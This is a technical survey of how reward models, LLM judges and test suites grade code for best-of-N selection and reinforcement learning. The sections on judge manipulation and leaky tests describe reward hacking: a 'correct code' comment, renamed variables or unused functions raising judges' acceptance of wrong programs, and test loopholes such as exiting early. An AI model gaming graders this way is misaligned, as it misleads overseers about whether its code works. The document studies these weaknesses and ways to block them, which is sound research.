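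Neither Qwen3 model is an R1 distill, and no one has yet combined this reward with Aletheia's lists. Combining them would require explanations of what is wrong with each program. Aletheia's labels don't provide these because they come from running tests, which show that a program fails but not why. Wang and colleagues rely on people for the explanations, since even the strongest models they tested missed most of the points that people made.

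## Use in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are often more accurate judges of contest programs than scalar reward models, but they take far more compute to run. A reasoning model can take hours to compare 64 programs in every possible pair, while a scalar model can score them all in seconds. This difference matters most in training, which can require hundreds of thousands of grades. Training with rewards from CodeScaler, a scalar model from February 2026, gave slightly better results than training with rewards from tests. Experiments that use a general reasoning model to provide the reward are much harder to find.

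### What it costs to rank 64 programs

Suppose that the task takes 500 tokens, each program takes another 500, and a reasoning model writes 8,000 tokens before each verdict.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 64 | 64,000 | 0 |
| Reasoning model, one program at a time | 64 | 64,000 | 512,000 |
| Reasoning model, every pair once | 2,016 | 3.0 million | 16.1 million |
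| Reasoning model, ten tests for the task | 1 | 500 | 8,000 |

A server that generates 2,000 tokens a second in total would take about four minutes to score the 64 programs one at a time and more than two hours to compare every pair. Showing each pair in both orders would double the comparison time. Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler scores eight programs in 0.31 seconds on one GPU, so 64 would take about 2.5 seconds.

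A knockout tournament among 64 programs needs only 63 comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best program. If only one program is correct, it has to win six rounds to be selected. A judge that is right 67% of the time would select it 9% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would select it 53% of the time.

Having a reasoning model write tests takes the least inference compute for a large pool of candidate programs, because the same ten tests can be used for every candidate. Testing 64 candidates then requires 640 short checks, which is easy for contest programs but may be impractical for a large project.

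A scalar model can also cut the pool to eight programs, and a reasoning model can then compare all 28 pairs of those programs. This takes 224,000 written tokens, about 1.4% of the number needed to compare every pair in the full pool of 64. It works only if the eight include a correct program, but Themis-RM's success at placing correct contest programs in its top ten of 40 suggests that they usually would.

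### Filtering before ranking

Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a different two-step method in *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*. A quick check first discards some of the programs, and a small reward model ranks the rest. With ten tests from the full suite as the check, the method was 11.65 times as fast as running every test and 8.33% less accurate. In the 2026 revision, the figures are 11.64 times and 8.26%.

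These are averages over several benchmarks, and the loss in accuracy is relative. The table shows the revised results for contest problems, with programs written by two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The accuracy columns show how often the top choice among 64 programs was correct. Methods labelled "most frequent" rank the surviving programs by how often the model wrote each one.

| Method | 7B programs (%) | 14B programs (%) | Programs per second (7B) |
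|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 6.3 | 12.9 | 23 |
| One test, then most frequent | 15.7 | 22.8 | 132 |
| One test, then reward model | 16.9 | 25.5 | 58 |
| Ten tests, then most frequent | 17.1 | 25.8 | 121 |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1 | 28.1 | 66 |
| Every test | 20.7 | 32.0 | 3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the tests. After ten tests, the reward model adds only one point for programs from the 7B model and about two for those from the 14B model, and it halves the speed. In the first version of the paper, adding the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy on HumanEval from 92.5% with ten tests alone to 89.6%.

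Filtering programs without running them, by checking the syntax or using a linter (a tool that flags suspicious code), left the reward model's accuracy on the 7B programs at about 6.6%. The method therefore needs at least one trustworthy test. A reasoning model could write the missing tests, but a hard filter could discard every correct program because of one wrong expected output.

The filter helps because the reward model overrates programs with small faults. For example, some Python programs used /, which can give a fraction, where they needed //, which gives a whole number. This mistake appeared in 2.9% of all the contest programs and in 3.4% of the reward model's top 16, so the model was not penalizing it. Running a program once often exposes such a fault. The programs the filter discarded had been ranked an average of 31 places too high.

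At January 2026 cloud prices, grading 100,000 contest programs cost $28 with the full test suite, $1.30 to $2.40 with a filter and a reward model, and less than $0.70 with a filter alone. Orlanski and colleagues tested only single-file Python programs. In a large project, starting the environment may cost more than running the tests, which would make even a one-test filter expensive.

### CodeScaler as a replacement for tests

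CodeScaler began as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. To collect training pairs, Zhu and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to solve the 24,000 coding problems in DeepCoder's training set, using the problems' verified tests as the reward. They discarded the programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps and made 52,574 pairs from the rest. These programs resemble the ones a reward model has to grade during training because they come from a model partway through training.

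They also added pairs, equal to about 30% of the data, in which the worse program solved a different problem. Without such pairs, a model in training might get a high score for good code that ignores the task.

A program that doesn't parse fails every test, but a reward model may still give it a high score. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 0 to any answer without a single, complete block of valid Python. For all other answers, they converted the model's score *r* to ln(1 + e^*r*), which is always positive, so any valid program earns more than a broken one. For example, a score of −2 becomes 0.13 and a score of 5 becomes 5.01.

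They then trained new models on the DeepCoder problems with different rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved afterwards.

| Model and reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 13.8 | 19.0 | 61.7 | 5.4 | 25.0 |
| 8B, tests | 23.6 | 32.0 | 76.0 | 16.4 | 37.0 |
| 8B, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 18.5 | 23.2 | 67.6 | 8.0 | 29.3 |
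| 8B, AceCodeRM-7B | 22.8 | 28.3 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 33.2 |
| 8B, CodeScaler | 24.8 | 33.9 | 75.9 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| 14B, tests | 25.9 | 34.3 | 75.5 | 20.8 | 39.1 |
| 14B, CodeScaler | 27.6 | 39.3 | 81.6 | 24.9 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler beat the tests by an average of 1.6 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one. When the team used two other problem collections, KodCode and rStarCoder, whose tests are synthetic, the average gains were 0.6 to 2.2 points, though results on individual benchmarks fell by as much as 2.7. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to CodeScaler's finer scores, since it can still rank the programs in a group when all of them fail a test.

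However, CodeScaler hasn't removed the need for tests. It was trained on test results from the same DeepCoder problems, so in the main comparison it benefited from an earlier training run. On the other two collections, it was compared with weaker tests.

Its main promise is that training can continue on problems without tests. Adding 20,000 such problems, written by GPT-4o, raised the 8B model's average from 38.6% to 39.6%. The paper's advertised gain of 14.6 points from the enlarged collection is measured against the untrained model, and 13.6 of those points came without the extra problems.

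Success at selection was again a poor predictor of success in training. The first column of figures in the table below gives the percentage of problems solved by choosing among eight programs, and the second gives the percentage an 8B model solved after training on DeepCoder with each reward.

| Reward model | Choosing among eight (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 41.2 | 29.3 |
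| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 42.9 or 44.2 | 38.6 |

The paper gives two different averages for CodeScaler-8B's best-of-N selection. CodeScaler-1.7B, the smallest version, was the worst at selection, but training with it produced a much better model than training with Skywork did. This is partly because only the CodeScaler runs had safeguards against broken code. With the same safeguards, the Skywork-trained model reached about 32%, still below the model trained with CodeScaler-1.7B.

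Generated tests remain competitive for selection alone. On LiveCodeBench, CodeScaler-8B reached 41.3%, about two points below CURE. But CURE took 3.20 seconds per problem, about two-thirds of it to write tests.

CodeScaler sometimes scores a longer, wrong program above a shorter, correct one, which a model in training could exploit. When its top choice in a group was wrong, the code was 28% longer on average than when the top choice was correct. In one case, it gave 4.0 to a correct program of 278 characters and 7.5 to a wrong one of 661. Zhu and colleagues extended one training run from 250 to 650 steps to look for such exploitation. The scores and the share of correct programs kept rising together, so the model was evidently still learning to solve problems.

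### A judge that gives nearly everything full marks

Prompting a general model to grade answers requires no training pairs, but the scores may be useless as a reward. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a plan and had a second, fixed model turn it into a program. Half the reward came from running the program's tests. The other half was a quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan improved the second model's success rate.

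In one version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the quality score by following a written rubric. It gave full marks to 573 of 600 plans, or 95.5%.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judges as rewards for open-ended tasks, measures this problem by the share of answer pairs in a group that receive the same reward and the share of groups in which every answer does. If a judge gives full marks to 95.5% of answers at random, at least 91% of pairs will tie, and 69% of groups of eight will have identical rewards, which give GRPO nothing to learn from.

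The other groups can harm training, because GRPO can penalize an answer as heavily for a trivial deduction as for a complete failure. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If seven answers score 1.0 and one scores 0.9, the last gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

In Han and colleagues' experiment, training could continue because the other parts of the reward still varied. The system solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four code benchmarks with the judge, 52.3% with tests as the only reward, and 54.9% when a trained reward model scored the plans. The reward model was trained on sets of plans for the same problem, with each set containing one good plan and several with deliberately added faults.

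The judge was not a reasoning model, and it graded plans instead of programs, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 would fail in the same way. But reasoning models may have a milder form of the problem. On CodeJudgeBench's five-point scale, they often gave a correct and a wrong program the same score.

Other experiments come closer to using a judge as a reward for code, but without long reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge reads a Python solution to a school math problem, and the reward comes from its probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No". The code never runs, and the judge answers immediately. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the judge reads an answer and the reasoning given for it, without a reference solution, and can use at most 256 tokens for its verdict. A separate check on choosing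 among 16 programs, however, lets the judge work out its own approach first, with a budget of 24,576 tokens.

Such experiments may be rare because of the computing time they need. CodeScaler's training runs lasted 250 steps, with eight programs per problem and a batch size of 128. If each batch contained 128 problems, a run needs 256,000 grades. CodeScaler could produce them in under three hours on one GPU. A reasoning model that writes 8,000 tokens per grade would have to produce about two billion tokens, which would take the server in the earlier example 12 days.

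### Comments and names that sway a judge

Reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the reward, including features that have nothing to do with correctness. Moon and colleagues measured how much such features affect judges' verdicts. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem. They then changed comments or variable names, or added unused functions, without changing what any program did.

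Adding the comment "correct code" had the largest effect of the changes that favored a program. The table shows how often four judges accepted Python programs with and without the comment.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted (%) | With the comment (%) | Wrong programs accepted (%) | With the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.2 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 48.2 |
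| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 82.8 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 41.9 |

Suppose a model in training writes correct programs 30% of the time and receives a reward of 1 whenever Llama-3.1-70B accepts its program. Its average reward is 0.26. Doubling its share of correct programs would raise the average to 0.36, but adding the comment would raise it to 0.54. With GPT-4o as the judge, doubling the share of correct programs would yield a slightly higher average than adding the comment (0.66 against 0.62), but the comment would be far easier to learn.

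Replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings also raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs, from 36.5% to 48.2%. Adding eight unused functions raised it to 53%. Comments that misdescribed the task also lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs, from 84.7% to 60.5%.

None of these judges was a reasoning model, and all are now old. *Aletheia* showed that misleading comments can also affect reasoning models. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also cite work in which models trained to predict test results without running code remained brittle when programs were rewritten without changing their behavior. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) adds another manipulation, which attaches a confident explanation with a subtle logical flaw to unchanged code.

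Some of these tricks are easy to block. Deleting comments before grading removes four of the six kinds of change that Moon and colleagues tested, and it lowered the accuracy of the judges in CodeJudgeBench by only about one point. A program could also rename every variable in a standard way and delete unused functions. Asking the judge to write test cases first is less useful. It reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs from 11.7 to 6.7 points, but lowered Gemini's accuracy on the original programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

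### Tests that reward wrong programs

A test suite is unaffected by comments and names, but it can still accept a wrong program. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a flower-arranging problem from rStarCoder, where the input *n* can be as high as 30 but the synthetic tests stop at 9. A program that tries the possible arrangements one by one passes every test, since it explores only roughly 33,000 of them when *n* is 9. It would never finish on the largest inputs, because it would have to explore about 10^17 when *n* is 30.

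Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or the roughly 105 extra tests per problem from MBPP+. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and kept everything else the same.

The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but did little harm to the trained model. Its solve rate on new problems was only 0.2 percentage points lower than that of the model trained with the stronger tests, and the statistical upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the extra tests rejected. About 48% were truly wrong, so many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

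The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed level from the first training steps. The model wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, which suggests that training didn't teach it to look for gaps in the tests. Two other model families, with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results. A larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

The gaps were also easy to predict. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with higher counts tended to be the ones on which training later rewarded more wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). A developer can use this check to decide which problems need better tests, but it requires a stronger test suite to compare against the original.

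Faulty tests are common. Zhang cites an audit of two collections of real software issues in which 25% to 28.5% of the problems had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. Other studies reached different conclusions about how much harm false rewards do, mainly because they examined different kinds of error. In one study, random mistakes in up to 15% of verdicts did little damage because they average out. In another, false rewards that followed a consistent pattern slowed learning or made it collapse.

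Weak tests and biased judges both make consistent mistakes, but a judge's mistakes are easier to exploit widely. If some problems lack a test for large inputs, a model can exploit the gap only on those problems, and only by writing a program that fits it. A comment that sways a judge can be added to every program. Tests can also have general loopholes, such as accepting a program that exits before the tests run or returns an object that claims to equal anything, but a secure testing environment can block these without interpreting the code's meaning.

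The evidence for the two risks also differs. Zhang measured the result of training, while Moon and colleagues measured only how judges react. A model can learn to add a comment that raises its score only if it sometimes writes one by chance. But the problem may appear even without training. According to Zhang, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that training against a judge with no reference answer inflated the judge's scores, and that choosing the highest-scoring of many answers did the same, in both code and math. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that convinces the judge.

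Having a strong model review programs that pass weak tests may not solve the problem either. In a small additional experiment, Zhang found that two leading models were poor at recognizing their own wrong programs that had passed the tests. Even the better reviewer did much worse on those than on a weaker model's errors.

### Verifying changes to whole repositories

Grading work on a real project usually means grading an agent's whole attempt, including the files it read, the commands it ran and the changes it made. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM, a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active per token), to do this. It reads the attempt and gives the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" as its score, without writing any reasoning. The training labels came from running each issue's tests.

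The team compared SWE-RM with earlier verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people. For each issue, each verifier chose one of 32 attempts by the same agent. The first row gives the success rate of a single attempt.

| Verifier | Runs tests | Qwen3-Coder-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Coder-Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless | yes | 52.6 | 65.0 |
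| SWE-Gym verifier | no | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE, test-running verifier | yes | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| DeepSWE, trained verifier | no | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | no | 62.0 | 74.6 |

Selecting attempts with Pan and colleagues' 2025 SWE-Gym verifier gave slightly worse results than not selecting, while selecting with SWE-RM added 8 to 10 points. Yet the two were almost equally good at separating successful attempts from failed ones across all issues, with AUCs of 0.776 and 0.783 on the Flash attempts. A verifier can get a high AUC by recognizing which issues are easy, but that doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue.

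The amount of text a verifier can read also matters. Earlier verifiers were mostly limited to 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the attempts in one of the team's tests fit within that limit. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens improved the verifier's selections from 67.4% to 74.4%. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, results could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong attempt with an unusually high score is enough to make the verifier choose incorrectly.

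For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, to the test result:

reward = 1 + *s* if the tests pass, *s* if they fail, and *s* − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

A failed attempt can't receive a higher reward than a successful one, however high its SWE-RM score. The score only ranks attempts with the same outcome, which leaves less room for exploitation than replacing the tests entirely.

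The model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of the issues, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. It also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. On those four, SWE-RM alone was about as good as tests alone, but a poorly calibrated reward model left the trained model 8 to 15 points behind. Combining tests with a trained verifier thus seems to work better than using either alone.

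Shum and colleagues compared only trained verifiers and methods that run tests, so it is unclear how a prompted reasoning model such as R1 would do. Pairwise judging, which suits reasoning models best, would take a lot of compute here because most attempts were between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long. If each attempt were 50,000 tokens, comparing all 496 pairs of 32 attempts would mean reading about 50 million tokens per issue, while scoring each attempt once would mean reading 1.6 million. A general reasoning model would therefore probably have to score attempts one at a time, the method with which reasoning models have been least accurate on contest programs.
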